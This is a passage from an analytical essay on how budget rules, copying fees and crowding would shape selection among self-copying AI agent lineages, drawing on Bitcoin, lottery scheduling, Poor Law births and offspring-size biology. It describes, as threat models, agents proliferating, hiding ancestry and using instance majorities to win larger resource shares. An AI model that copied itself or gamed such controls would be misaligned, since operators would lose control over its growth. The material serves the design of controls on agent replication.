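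For agents, budgets take the place of hash rates, and dividing a claim works like the proportional rule. If a rule lets a lineage gain by splitting, selection will favor lineages that happen to split, even if no agent notices the advantage or plans for it.

The argument depends on measuring something that a lineage cannot increase by splitting. Miners cannot create hashes by opening accounts, because each hash takes hardware and electricity. An agent's budget is only an entry in somebody's records, so whoever keeps the records has to make sure that a lineage cannot increase its total budget by splitting. If an operator allocates computing in proportion to the number of requests each instance submits, 32 copies can submit 32 times as many requests as one, and the operator is again allocating computing per copy.

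The proof also covers only one round of rewards. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) extends proportional payment to a whole run of the system, where a party's reward rises with the number of blocks it contributes to the final chain. That still leaves open what happens when miners spend their rewards on more hardware, which is closer to a growing lineage's situation.

Chance is a further complication, because Bitcoin gives the entire reward for a block to one winner and a small miner may wait years to win. Chen and colleagues show that if miners dislike risk, the only all-or-nothing rule that is symmetric, affordable, Sybil-proof and collusion-proof is one that never pays anyone. Miners do pool their efforts, and in 2019 the largest pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's total hash rate. A rule that divides each reward proportionally with certainty avoids the problem.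 By analogy, if agents received their computing in rare, large prizes, a lineage of many small instances might do better by merging some of them.

### Processes and lottery tickets

Operating systems had the same problem decades ago. A processor switches between many *processes*, which are running programs, and a program can start more processes at any time. Suppose two programs, each with one process, compete for one processor, and the scheduler (the part of the operating system that decides what runs next) gives every process an equal number of turns. If one program starts nine extra processes, it gets ten of every eleven turns.

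Waldspurger and Weihl (1994), in *Lottery Scheduling*, proposed giving processes tickets instead. The scheduler draws a ticket at random before each turn, and the process that holds it runs. A process with a tenth of the tickets gets about a tenth of the processor time. But if every new process came with new tickets, a program could still get more processor time by starting more processes.

Their system therefore has *currencies*. Suppose two users each have 500 of the system's base tickets, and each user's base tickets back a private currency. The first user runs one process. The second starts 32 processes and gives each 100 tickets in her own currency. Her 500 base tickets back all 3,200 of these, so each process holds the equivalent of 15.6 base tickets, and the 32 together win half the draws. If she doubles the number of tickets in her currency, each is worth half as much, and the first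 user still gets half the processor.

This is a parent-funded rule for processor time. A program can start as many processes as it likes, but they dilute only its own share. Waldspurger and Weihl's prototype for the Mach 3.0 operating-system core controlled the relative speeds of a wide range of applications, with overhead comparable to that of the standard scheduler. This is good evidence that a computer can enforce the division at every turn with little overhead. The processes were not an evolving population, though, so the prototype did not test selection.

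A lottery is fair only on average. A user with half the tickets can expect 50 of the next 100 turns, give or take about 5, and 5,000 of the next 10,000, give or take about 50. In *Stride Scheduling* (1995), Waldspurger and Weihl replaced the draw with a fixed calculation of whose turn comes next. Their method supports the same kind of resource management, but is more accurate and makes response times less variable. Dividing each block reward among miners would have a similar effect.

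If each new user account comes with its own base tickets, a program that can open accounts can get around currencies too, by multiplying accounts instead of processes. Only trusted software should therefore create base tickets, as with credit in Zhu and Wang's system.

### Where headcount still counts

Parent funding doesn't change the shares of anything that people or systems hand out per instance. If every instance has a vote, for example, A has 97% of the votes on day five under both arrangements.

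Shulman and Bostrom worry about elections decided by who can afford to create the most "voting-clones". The word "afford" implies that the creators pay for these copies. Parent funding would limit such copying to those with the money, but a rich lineage, or a frugal one whose copies need very little, could still buy a majority.

With such a majority, A could also vote to replace divided claims with a common pool, which would raise its share from 500 units to 970. The neutrality of divided claims is therefore safe only if a majority of instances cannot change how the operator shares out computing.

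Attention can have a similar effect. Suppose a marketplace lists every instance separately and customers choose from the list at random. About 97 of every 100 jobs then go to A. If the jobs pay, A earns more because it has more copies, even though each parent funded its copies honestly. Listing each lineage once would avoid this, because each type has ten lineages. But the marketplace would need to know which instances are related, which may be difficult if agents can hide their ancestry.

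The rule can fail most completely when someone chooses the parents of the next generation. Suppose that on day five a developer picks 20 of the 330 instances at random, deletes the rest, and gives each survivor a new claim of 50 units. On average, 19.4 of the 20 survivors would be type A, and the chance that no B instance survives would be slightly better than even. A would then have all or nearly all of the resources, even though copying had gained it no units before the draw. If the developer instead weighted the draw by the size of each instance's claim, the two types would be equally likely to be picked.

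New variants are also likely to appear more often in A, because they can arise only through copying. In five days A makes 310 copies, while B makes none. If one copy in a hundred were altered in a way that made it better at its work, A would have about three improvements to build on. Parent funding reduces this advantage only if it reduces the number of copies.

### Poor relief and birth rates

The equations take copying rates as given, but parents may also copy more when someone else pays. England's Old Poor Law offers some evidence about humans. Until 1834, each parish (a local district) taxed property to support its poor, and many parishes paid farm labourers an allowance for each child after the first two, three or four. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that this encouraged labourers to marry early and have more children than they could support.

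Boyer (1989), in *Malthus Was Right After All*, tested the claim on 214 parishes in twelve counties of south-eastern England. He used census returns for the number of births in each parish from 1826 to 1830, and an 1832 government questionnaire for its rules on relief. He compared births per 100 families in parishes with and without allowances, adjusting for labourers' income, population density, crowding in houses, child deaths, cottage industry and whether labourers had plots of land.

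The usual allowance was 1.5 shillings a week per child, or £3.90 a year, when a farm labourer earned about £28 a year. The value of a birth to the parents depended on how many children a family needed to qualify for payments. The table assumes births two and a half years apart and gives the value of the payments at the time of the birth that started them.

| Allowance begins at | Value to the parents | Extra births, Boyer's preferred estimate | Extra births, simpler regression |
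|---|---|---|---|
| Three children | £17.70, or 63% of a year's earnings | 25% | 13% |
| Four children | £9.40, or 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Five or more | Nothing if payments stopped when the eldest was 10, £7.60 if at 12 | 17% | 9%, not statistically significant |

The two sets of estimates differ because of how Boyer measured child deaths. The simpler regression uses deaths per birth, so any error in the count of births affects both sides of the comparison. The preferred method corrects for this, though it only narrowly passes a statistical check on its assumptions. Births were higher where parishes paid allowances in both sets of estimates, but the size of the difference varies by about a factor of two.

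The figure for five or more children is odd, because such a small and distant payment should have had little effect. Boyer suggests that these parishes may have kept paying until the children were older, or that parents may have spaced births more closely to qualify, but had no data to check either idea.

Parishes could also have adopted allowances because they already had many large families. Boyer tested for this by predicting each parish's allowance policy from its share of workers in farming and its distance from London, and found no sign of it. But the test depends on how well those two measures predict policy, and distance from London predicted it poorly. The census did not record women's ages, so a parish with many young wives would seem to have a high birth rate for that reason alone, and Boyer could not tell whether couples married earlier or had more children once married.

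Boyer was replying to the historian James Huzel, who had compared parishes in Kent and found that those with allowances tended to have lower birth and marriage rates. Huzel had also found that births rose in most of a group of 22 parishes after they abolished allowances. Boyer objected that these comparisons did not adjust for other factors. A parish might have abolished allowances because wages had risen, and higher wages could also have raised births.

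Later historians have mostly disagreed with Malthus. Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the 1851 census, the first to break down the English population by age, sex and marital status together. They compared marriage patterns in counties where wage supplements had been common with those elsewhere, and concluded that "Malthus was mistaken". Their marriage data are better than Boyer's, but describe whole counties seventeen years after the old system ended. Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, compared parishes before the reform and found no evidence for any of the social costs that critics of the old system had alleged.

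It is also unclear how many families received these payments. Boyer reports that more than 90% of south-eastern parishes had child allowances in 1824, but a parish could have the policy and rarely use it. Clark and Page note that parishes which had no fixed rule and paid only "large families" often said such payments were uncommon. According to the University of Cambridge, the historian Samantha Williams found that payments in two Bedfordshire communities went almost entirely to the elderly and to single mothers. So Boyer's result is reasonable but disputed evidence that parents have more children when others share the cost.

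Relief may have affected child survival more than births. *The new poor law and the health of the population* estimates that the cuts in relief spending after 1834 raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8–10%. Support from a common fund can therefore enlarge a lineage by helping more offspring survive, even if nobody has more births.

But selection also requires families to differ in their response and to pass that difference on, so more births or fewer deaths are not enough. Boyer counted births by parish and did not follow families, and the allowances spread only after 1795, less than two generations before the reform. Selection among agents does not require any response to price. Type A copies once a day whoever pays, and it still gets nearly all the computing from a common pool.

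## How much to give each copy: the trade-off between size and number

If a lineage's instances earn nothing, splitting its claim among more of them doesn't change its resource share. If they do earn, the size of each holding matters. A lineage with 400 units could keep them all in one instance, give 16 each to twenty-five instances, or give 4 each to a hundred, and these arrangements would probably earn different amounts. Parent funding may then favour some rates of copying over others, even though only the parent pays for the copies.

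Biologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1940s. A fish has a limited amount of yolk and can put it into many small eggs or fewer large ones. Large eggs usually give young fish a better start.

### The Smith–Fretwell model

In 1974 the ecologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell published the model on which most later work builds. A parent divides a budget M equally among its offspring. If each gets an amount s (its "size"), the parent makes M/s of them. An offspring of size s succeeds with probability f(s), where success means surviving to reproduce. The parent can therefore expect

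W(s) = (M/s) × f(s)

successful offspring. A larger s raises f(s) but lowers M/s. W is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

f′(s) = f(s)/s

The left side is what one more unit adds to an offspring's chance of success. The right side is the average success per unit already spent. The parent should make its offspring larger while the next unit adds more than the average, and put the unit towards another offspring once it adds less. *Maternal provisioning of offspring and the use of those resources during ontogeny* (Berg, Hendry and colleagues, 2001) describes the same stopping point for fish. Eggs are the right size when enlarging them further would add no more to the mother's fitness than spending the same yolk on extra eggs.

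One can also find the best size on a graph of success against size. A straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope f(s)/s, the success per unit spent. The best size for the parent is at the point where this line is steepest, and there the line touches the curve without crossing it.

Suppose that offspring with 10 units or less always die, and that larger ones succeed with probability 1 − 10/s. A parent with 1,000 units then has these options:

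| Size of each offspring | Number of offspring | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 20 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 40 | 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The best size for the parent is 20 units, at which half of the offspring fail. Each offspring would do better with 100 units, but a parent that gave each one that much would have about a third as many successful offspring.

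The budget M does not appear in the condition for the best size, so a parent with 2,000 units should also make offspring of size 20, and make 100 of them. *Maternal Size and Age Shape Offspring Size in a Live-Bearing Fish* describes the prediction that females with additional resources will have more offspring rather than larger ones.

The best size depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Maternal effects on offspring size and number in mosquitofish, Gambusia holbrooki* describes Smith and Fretwell's curve as one of diminishing returns, where each unit adds less than the one before. The example also has a threshold, because the first 10 units achieve nothing on their own. Without a threshold, the first unit would do the most good, so the best size would be the smallest possible.

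The model makes several other simplifying assumptions:

- The parent spends its whole budget on offspring, in equal parts.
- Doubling the size of each offspring exactly halves the number.
- An offspring's success depends on its own size and not on how many others it competes with.
- Having more offspring now does not harm the parent's chances of having more later.
- There is only one resource to divide.

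*Multiple resources and the optimal balance between size and number of offspring* (1988) drops the last assumption. If a plant must put both carbon and nitrogen into its seeds, the best allocation does depend on how much of each it has. An agent might likewise give each copy several resources, such as processor time, storage and credit with suppliers, so the best endowment could differ between rich and poor parents.

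### Growth of a lineage that reinvests

A copy that succeeds can earn money and pay for copies of its own, so the growth rate of an agent's lineage is a more useful measure than the number of survivors. *Brood size in an uncertain world* makes a related distinction between the brood size that gives young animals the best chance of survival and the one that makes the population grow fastest.

Let each instance hold capital k, meaning the computing or money it works with. (In the earlier equation for divided claims, k was a set-up cost.) The instance earns y(k) per period and has a running cost of m, so its surplus is y(k) − m. Suppose the lineage spends its entire surplus on new copies and gives each one capital k. A lineage of N instances can then fund N × (y(k) − m)/k copies per period. Both its headcount and its capital grow at the rate

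r = (y(k) − m)/k

The growth rate is highest where y′(k) = (y(k) − m)/k. This is Smith and Fretwell's condition with surplus in place of success, so the ruler method works here too.

Nobody has measured y(k) for real agents, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that y(k) = 10√k, so an instance needs four times the capital to earn twice as much, and that m = 20. The table shows lineages that each start with 1,600 units and reinvest at the end of every period.

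| Capital per instance | Earnings | Surplus | Growth rate per period | Lineage's capital after five periods | Instances after five periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 16 | 40 | 20 | 1.25 | 92,300 | 5,770 |
| 64 | 80 | 60 | 0.94 | 43,700 | 680 |
| 400 | 200 | 180 | 0.45 | 10,300 | 26 |

The best endowment is 16 units, which lets the lineage multiply its capital by 2.25 each period. An instance with 400 units has nine times the surplus of an instance with 16, but ties up twenty-five times the capital.

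These earnings change the earlier conclusion that parent funding makes copying close to neutral. A single instance with 400 units has a surplus of 180, while twenty-five instances with 16 units each have a combined surplus of 500. Copying therefore raises the lineage's surplus even though the parent funds every copy. The surplus is largest at 16 units per instance and shrinks if the lineage splits further. A hundred instances sharing the same 400 units would only just cover their running costs.

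So a parent-funded rule limits profitable copying, unlike a common pool, but the limit could still allow a great many copies. The limit also depends on the price of computing. If a copy earns a√k from an endowment of k and costs m to run, the best endowment is 4m²/a² and the highest growth rate is a²/4m. Halving the running cost from 20 to 10 would lower the best endowment from 16 units to 4 and raise the growth rate from 1.25 to 2.5. In this example, cheaper computing favours lineages that make more copies with smaller endowments.

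The formula gives an upper limit on growth. A lineage that reinvests only part of its surplus grows more slowly, and crowding would reduce what each instance can earn.

### Minimum endowments and copying fees

A required minimum below 16 units has no effect on a lineage that already gives each copy 16, but it helps lineages that would otherwise give less than the minimum. A lineage instructed to give each copy 5 units grows at a rate of 0.47, which rises to 1.16 if the rule forces it to give 10. A low minimum could speed up the growth of the most reckless lineages by stopping them from wasting their capital.

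A minimum above 16 units slows growth. A minimum of 64 lowers the highest possible rate from 1.25 to 0.94, and a minimum of 400 lowers it to 0.45. Even at 0.45, the lineage's capital more than doubles every two periods. Each further increase has a smaller effect because the copies use the extra capital productively. At these larger sizes, the minimum has to roughly quadruple to halve the growth rate.

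A minimum can also remove the advantage of lineages that give each copy less. Suppose one lineage gives each copy 16 units, another gives 64, and they start with equal capital. After five periods, the first has 68% of their combined capital and 89% of the instances. If every copy must have at least 64 units, the two lineages grow at the same rate and selection between them stops.

A minimum amount for each copy works only if the copy keeps the money. Otherwise a parent could give its copy 64 units, take 48 back a minute later and use them for the next copy. The lineage would then grow as if there were no minimum.

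A fixed fee for each copy works differently. If the parent pays a fee F that leaves the lineage, a copy costs k + F in total and the growth rate becomes

r = (y(k) − m)/(k + F)

On the graph, the straight line now starts F units to the left of the origin, so it is less steep and touches the curve further to the right, at a larger endowment.

| Fee per copy | Best endowment | Highest growth rate |
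|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 36 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.63 |

A fee on each copy leads parents to fund their copies better, even if nobody orders them to. A lineage that makes many small copies pays the fee many times, so lineages that make fewer, larger copies outgrow it. A fee of 32 and a minimum of 64 both lead to copies with 64 units, but the lineage grows at 0.63 with the fee and at 0.94 with the minimum. Growth is slower with the fee because the fee, like a copying tax, leaves the lineage.

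A refundable bond falls in between, because it slows the lineage as a fee would, but only until the refund.

### Experiments on birds, lizards and fish

The ornithologist David Lack proposed in 1947 that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. If a pair has too many chicks, it cannot feed them all, and fewer survive than in a smaller brood. Hardin had Lack's work in mind when he wrote that birds that breed too much can leave fewer descendants.

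Lack tested his idea by changing the number of eggs in nests, and other ornithologists made this their standard method. They often found that birds could raise more chicks than they naturally had, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The usual explanation is that a large brood wears out the parents, so they have fewer young in later years. An agent that spends its working capital on copies also earns less afterwards, although it does not wear out. In the growth formula, every instance therefore keeps its capital k and pays for copies only out of surplus.

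Most reptiles and fish do not feed their young, so what the mother puts into the egg is nearly all she gives them. That makes them a closer parallel to an agent that gives its copy an endowment and then leaves it alone. Lack argued in 1954 that selection in such animals should favour a compromise between the number of eggs and their size.

Sinervo (1990), in *The Evolution of Maternal Investment in Lizards*, compared populations of a North American lizard. Californian females laid about 7 eggs of 0.65 grams, and females in Washington State laid about 12 eggs of 0.40 grams. The clutches had almost the same total weight, 4.6 and 4.8 grams, as one would expect if the mothers had similar resources and divided them differently. Sinervo also removed up to half the yolk from some eggs. About 70% of these eggs still produced viable hatchlings, but the smaller hatchlings ran more slowly.

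Running speed in a laboratory is only indirectly related to survival. Sinervo, Doughty and colleagues (1992), in *Allometric Engineering*, therefore released 1,668 hatchlings of another species, the side-blotched lizard, at two places in California over two seasons. They removed yolk from some eggs, which made those hatchlings about 18% smaller. They made others about 20% larger by operating on the mothers early in egg formation, leaving only two or three eggs to receive the yolk of a whole clutch. They searched for the young after a month and again the following spring.

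Eggs of intermediate size gave mothers the most surviving young in seven of eight comparisons (two sites, two years, and first or later clutches). This is good evidence that the best size is intermediate. Because the experimenters changed egg size themselves, the result does not merely reflect healthier mothers laying larger eggs. The model's explanation only partly held, since the largest hatchlings consistently survived best in only two of the eight comparisons. Large female hatchlings generally did well, but an intermediate size was often best for males, perhaps because adult males attack young males.

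The lizards' eggs also did not closely match the best size. Between the first clutch and later ones, the best size rose by about 50% where it changed, but actual eggs grew by only about 11%. Sinervo and colleagues suggest a physical limit, since eggs above 0.48 grams often get stuck in the mother or burst as she lays them. Agents have no such limit on what they can transfer, so selection might bring their endowments closer to the best size if that size stays the same for long enough.

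Berg and colleagues cite an experiment by Sigurd Einum and Ian Fleming, published in 2000, as confirming that the average egg size in Atlantic salmon populations maximises the mother's fitness rather than that of each offspring. Young salmon from larger eggs generally survive better, so mothers are giving up some of each offspring's chance of survival to produce more offspring, as in the example where half the offspring fail.

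The model also predicts that the best size is larger where conditions are worse. *Environmental Quality Predicts Optimal Egg Size in the Wild* (Rollinson and Hutchings, 2013) describes an experiment that released 30,516 young salmon into eight stream environments in Nova Scotia, about 3,000 in most. The fish came from 45 mothers whose eggs differed in size. Some months later the researchers caught 1,210 of the young with electric fishing gear and used genetic tests to trace 1,084 to their mothers, which let them estimate how the chance of recapture rose with egg size in each stream.

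The estimated best egg size ranged from 41.8 to 54.0 milligrams in dry weight and was larger in the poorer streams. It rose by about 0.9 milligrams for each extra milligram in the smallest egg that gave a fish any real chance of survival. This relationship rests on eight data points, and the estimate for each stream is very uncertain. Most of the estimates also lie near or beyond the largest eggs in the experiment. The direction still matches the model's prediction, and it suggests that the best amount to give a copy depends on how hard it is for a new instance to become established.

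Larger eggs are not always better. *Bigger is not always better* found that small brown trout eggs survived incubation at higher rates than large ones. In *Offspring size effects vary over fine spatio-temporal scales in Atlantic salmon*, young fish that emerged early benefited from coming from large eggs at one spot in a stream but not at another. Fish that emerged later did not benefit at either spot, possibly because the earlier ones had already grown or taken the territories.

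The prediction that richer parents make more offspring of the same size also fits salmon poorly. Among the six Norwegian females that Berg and colleagues studied, the two smallest (1.5 and 3.5 kilograms) laid eggs of less than 0.06 grams, while the other four (6 to 8 kilograms) laid eggs of 0.11 to 0.14 grams. Six fish are a small sample, but *Maternal Size and Age Shape Offspring Size in a Live-Bearing Fish* lists similar patterns in invertebrates, other fish and birds.

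Differences in wealth can also hide the trade-off. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) notes that comparisons between species often fail to show the expected inverse relation between size and number, and proposes a correction for the resources available to each species. Similarly, if rich lineages of agents make more copies and also fund each copy better, an observer may see no trade-off even though each lineage faces one.

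### Fertility and descendants in Quebec

Human genealogies can show whether having more children leads to more descendants several generations later. Galor and Klemp (2014), in *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, used Quebec parish registers covering 471,412 people born between 1572 and 1799. They counted the descendants of people born in the colony by 1685, over four generations.

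Galor and Klemp used the time between a couple's wedding and the birth of their first child instead of simply comparing large and small families. That comparison would mislead, because wealthy parents might have more children and also bring them up better. Couples in Quebec generally tried to conceive as soon as they married, so the delay depended partly on how fertile they were and partly on luck. Galor and Klemp tried to isolate the part due to luck by comparing siblings and adjusting for age at marriage, literacy and other differences.

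Couples whose first child was born 65 weeks after the wedding had the most descendants in the long run. The median delay was 53 weeks, so these couples were somewhat less fertile than is typical. The table compares them with highly fertile couples, whose first child was born after 38 weeks.

| Generation | Descendants of the moderately fertile couples, compared with the highly fertile |
|---|---|
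| Children | 0.3 fewer |
| Grandchildren | 0.6 more |
| Great-grandchildren | 9.5 more |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 15 more |

Children of less fertile parents were more likely to survive, marry and be educated, and they married earlier. A similar study of three generations in Finland, *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, also reports a trade-off between the number of children and how well those children did.

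The Quebec result supports the idea that the fastest reproducer need not have the most descendants. But the effect is modest. People in the sample had 294 great-great-grandchildren on average, so 15 more is a gain of about 5%. The sample also excludes anyone with no great-great-grandchildren. If lineages with few children were more likely to die out, this exclusion would make moderate fertility look better than it was.

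An advantage in descendants also produces little selection unless children inherit the trait. Galor and Klemp put the heritability of the delay at 0.04, so inherited differences account for only about 4% of the variation. An agent, by contrast, can pass on an instruction about endowments word for word. If the advantage exists for agents, even a 5% advantage over four generations could therefore shift a population of them much faster than it shifted the people of Quebec.

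### Copies that start fully competent

The main reason to doubt that this trade-off applies to AI agents is that a new copy has nothing to learn. A lizard from an egg with less yolk is smaller and slower, but a copy that starts with 1 unit of computing can be as competent as a parent with 1,000. The endowment only determines how long the copy can run and how much computing it can use at once.

In the extreme case, every instance earns 40 units per period and costs 20 to run, however much capital it holds. The growth rate is then 20/k, which rises as the endowment k shrinks. The best endowment is therefore the smallest that lets a copy reach its first payment. For a copy that costs 1 unit a day and is first paid after two days, that is 2 units. Budget division would do little to restrain such copies, and lineages that gave each copy very little would take over.

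A required minimum slows growth much more here than in the earlier example, because the copy has no use for the extra money. As long as each instance must keep the minimum, doubling it halves the growth rate.

| Required minimum | Growth rate if earnings are 10√k | Growth rate if earnings are always 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

So the less a copy needs its endowment, the weaker parent funding is by itself and the more a mandatory minimum adds to it.

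Irregular income does not necessarily lead parents to give each copy more, even though a copy with savings can survive a bad week. Suppose a copy costs 1 unit a day to run and each day earns either 2 units, with a probability of 60%, or nothing. If its money runs out, it stops for good. A copy that starts with s units then has a 1 − (2/3)^s chance of never running out. The table shows how many lasting copies a parent can expect from 12 units.

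| Endowment | Chance that a copy lasts | Lasting copies, no fee | Lasting copies, fee of 1 unit per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 56% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Without a fee, the parent does best by starting twelve copies with 1 unit each, although two thirds of them will fail. The first unit of savings protects a copy most, so the parent gains more by giving a unit to a new copy than by giving a second unit to an existing one. Simons (2007), in *Selection for increased allocation to offspring number under environmental unpredictability*, similarly argues that unpredictable conditions can favour number over size. Even a small fee raises the best amount per copy from 1 unit to 2.

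A large endowment becomes worthwhile when small ones achieve little or nothing. Hardware can set a minimum, since a model will not run if it does not fit into the memory an instance can rent. Slow payment can also set one. If customers pay only for finished projects and a project takes a month, a copy with three weeks of funds earns nothing. A marketplace might also demand a deposit before an agent can bid for work, or customers might avoid agents without a track record, so that a new copy has to survive a long period with few jobs. In the salmon streams, the best egg size rose with the smallest workable size, and the best endowment should rise with these minimums in the same way.

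Capital also matters more if it improves a copy's work. A copy that can afford to check its answers, or try several approaches to a problem, may win contracts that a poorer copy would lose. If customers give each job to the best bidder, a small difference in computing power could decide who gets paid. But if jobs are simple and plentiful, the poorer copy would do just as well.

A successor that its parent trains from scratch is a partial exception, because this training is slow and, in Hintze's experiment, passed on only part of the parent's ability. The parent has to pay for the training, much as a lizard has to supply its eggs with yolk, and a successor that gets too little training may never earn enough to cover its own costs.

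A fairly inexpensive experiment could test which of these cases is closest to real agents. An experimenter could start several hundred copies of one agent in the same market, give them budgets ranging from an hour's running costs to a year's, and count how many were supporting themselves some months later. Varying the budgets would be equivalent to removing yolk from lizard eggs. If the smallest budgets produced the most self-supporting copies per unit of money spent, making parents pay for their copies would not by itself stop lineages from multiplying about as fast as they could earn.

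## Does crowding favour slower copying?

The growth rates in the previous section assume that a lineage can always rent more computing and find more work for its copies. In a crowded population it can't. Crowding doesn't always favour slow copying, although many ecologists once believed that it favours animals that breed late, have few young and provide for them well. Crowding and parent funding are also separate conditions, so evidence about crowding doesn't show that making parents pay for their copies would favour slow, careful copiers.

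In the earlier example with two types of agent, type A doubles in number every day, type B's ten instances never copy, and by day seven 1,290 instances need 1 unit each from a common pool of 1,000. Suppose the operator shuts down instances at random each day from then on until 1,000 remain. B can expect to lose about two instances on day seven and half of the rest each day after that, so it will probably be extinct within another week. If the operator instead refuses to start new copies once 1,000 instances are running, B keeps all ten of its instances and A stops at 990. Whether crowding eliminates the slow copiers therefore depends on how the operator enforces the limit, since in both cases copies draw on the common pool and not on their parents' resources.

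### r-selection and K-selection

The belief about slow breeding goes back to the logistic equation, the standard simple model of a population that fills its environment:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

Here X is the size of the population, r is its growth rate per head without crowding, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the resources can sustain. If r is 0.69 per day and K is 1,000, a population of ten doubles in about a day. At 500 the growth rate per head is half of r, and at 1,000 growth stops.

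In *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967), Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson imagined animals colonising an empty island. At first food is plentiful, and selection favours whichever animals gather the most food and turn it into offspring fastest. MacArthur and Wilson called this *r-selection*. Once the island is full, *K-selection* takes over and favours animals that can replace themselves "at the lowest food level" (quoted in Martin and Steinsaltz, 2026, *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*).

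K-selection in this sense can act on agents even if no parent pays for its copies. Suppose that some instances in the common pool waste computing and need 2 units a day, while thrifty ones need 1. When 500 instances share the 1,000 units, each gets 2. With more instances than that, the wasteful ones get too little and stop, but the thrifty ones can keep multiplying until there are 1,000 of them. The thrifty instances win because they need less computing. They win even if they copy more slowly, but the slower copying doesn't help them.

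The link with slow breeding came later. *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002) reports that MacArthur and Wilson's evolutionary predictions fill a single paragraph. In 1970 the ecologist Eric Pianka turned them into a table of traits, which he had developed for an elementary biology class. He listed rapid development, early reproduction, small bodies and short lives under r-selection, and the opposite traits under K-selection. K-selected animals would also have few offspring and invest heavily in each. Someone who expects parent funding to produce careful parents is relying on Pianka's table more than on MacArthur and Wilson.

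### Fruit flies and bacteria

Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala tested the theory in 1981 by rearing some populations of fruit flies at low density and others at high density. Reznick and colleagues report that the uncrowded populations came to grow faster than the crowded ones at low density, but more slowly at high density.

A follow-up, *Density-Dependent Natural Selection and Trade-Offs in Life History Traits* (1991), began with six fly populations that had lived uncrowded for nearly 200 generations. Mueller, Ayala and a colleague moved samples of them into crowded cultures. After 25 generations, the crowded populations grew faster than the originals at high density and more slowly at low density. Both groups had the same ancestors, so this is good evidence that crowding can reverse which flies do best.

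But the crowded flies' larvae ate faster, competed better for food and formed their pupae higher above it, rather than becoming slow and careful. Reznick and colleagues conclude that the experiments support MacArthur and Wilson's claim about competition but not Pianka's predictions about life histories. They interpret a study of wild pitcher-plant mosquitoes the same way, because populations that lived at different densities differed in competitive ability but not in life history.

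Adapting to crowding does not always measurably slow growth at low density, either. *Adaptation to larval crowding in Drosophila ananassae* describes another species of fruit fly after 69 generations of crowding. The crowded populations averaged 56 flies per vial, against 44 for the controls, and grew faster at high density. At low density the two groups grew about equally fast, although the measurements were noisy enough to hide a modest difference.

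The theory fitted bacteria less well. Leo Luckinbill first tried the experiment on them in 1978, and his results conflicted with those from the flies. In a longer study, *An Experimental Analysis of a Life History Theory* (1984), he kept *E. coli* under crowded or uncrowded conditions for up to 400 generations, then made the strains compete in pairs. He found no trade-off, because both regimes had selected for growth. The bacteria could also survive up to seven weeks of starvation at high density, so the same cells could grow fast when food was plentiful and survive when it ran out.

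Agents may resemble the bacteria more than the flies. An agent's instruction about when to copy can change without affecting how well the agent works or how much computing it needs. If faster copying has no such side effects, crowding gives slow copiers no advantage to make up for copying less often. This is an inference from how agents store their instructions, and nobody has tested it on a crowded population of agents.

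### Critics and a partial rehabilitation

By the early 1980s most biologists regarded r- and K-selection as out of date, partly because of how they had used it. Reznick and colleagues give the example of a 1976 comparison of two lizard species. One matured earlier and laid more clutches, so the researcher classed it as r-selected and predicted that it would have more food and use it less efficiently. Most of the predictions held, but nobody knew whether either population was crowded or what killed the lizards, and predators could have produced the same differences.

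The theory that replaced it is based on the ages at which animals die. Selection favours breeding earlier when adults are more likely to die, and breeding later, with less put into each attempt, when the young are more likely to die. An equal rise in deaths at every age does not change what selection favours, unless crowding affects some ages more than others. By analogy, if users routinely close agents that have been running for a week, agents that copy in their first few days will have an advantage, whoever pays for the copies.

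Reznick and colleagues studied guppies in Trinidad, where some streams contain large predatory fish and others, above waterfalls, do not. Guppies that live with the predators mature earlier and put more into reproduction. When researchers moved such guppies to safer streams, their descendants evolved to mature later and put less into reproduction. This fits the theory about deaths. But in a simulation based on field data, the fast-breeding guppies had the higher population growth rate in both kinds of stream, which implies that slower breeding should never have evolved.

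The simulation left out crowding. A later analysis included it and found that fast and slow guppies were equally fit in their own streams. Reznick and colleagues therefore accept that crowding affects selection, alongside predators, food supply and a changing environment, and reject only the idea that it produces one fixed package of slow traits.

*Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions* (2014) raises a different objection, which concerns K itself. It argues that the logistic equation confuses the ability to use resources efficiently with the ability to compete for them. An animal that eats less leaves more food for everyone, so it is unclear why it should outbreed neighbours that eat more while it is still rare. If an animal instead takes food from others, it will outbreed them, but its population need not become denser.

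This distinction matters for agents because the funding rule affects which ability selection favours. If instances draw on a common pool and can get more by submitting more requests, crowding favours those that take the most, much as it favoured the larvae that ate fastest. If each lineage has its own budget and cannot draw on another's, it can gain by wasting less but not by taking more.

### Growth rate or lifetime offspring

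Biologists have two common measures of reproductive success. One is the growth rate r, which depends on how many offspring an individual has and how soon it has them. The other is R₀, the expected number of offspring over a lifetime, which ignores timing. *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (Mylius and Diekmann, 1995) showed that selection can maximise either of these, or something else, depending on how crowding acts.

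The two simplest cases appear in Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?* If crowding adds the same death rate μ for every individual, then

r when crowded = r when uncrowded − μ

Subtracting the same number from every type's growth rate leaves their order unchanged, so the type with the highest uncrowded r wins. If crowding instead acts on a stage of life that the evolving trait does not affect, it multiplies every type's lifetime offspring by the same factor φ:

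R₀ when crowded = φ × R₀ when uncrowded

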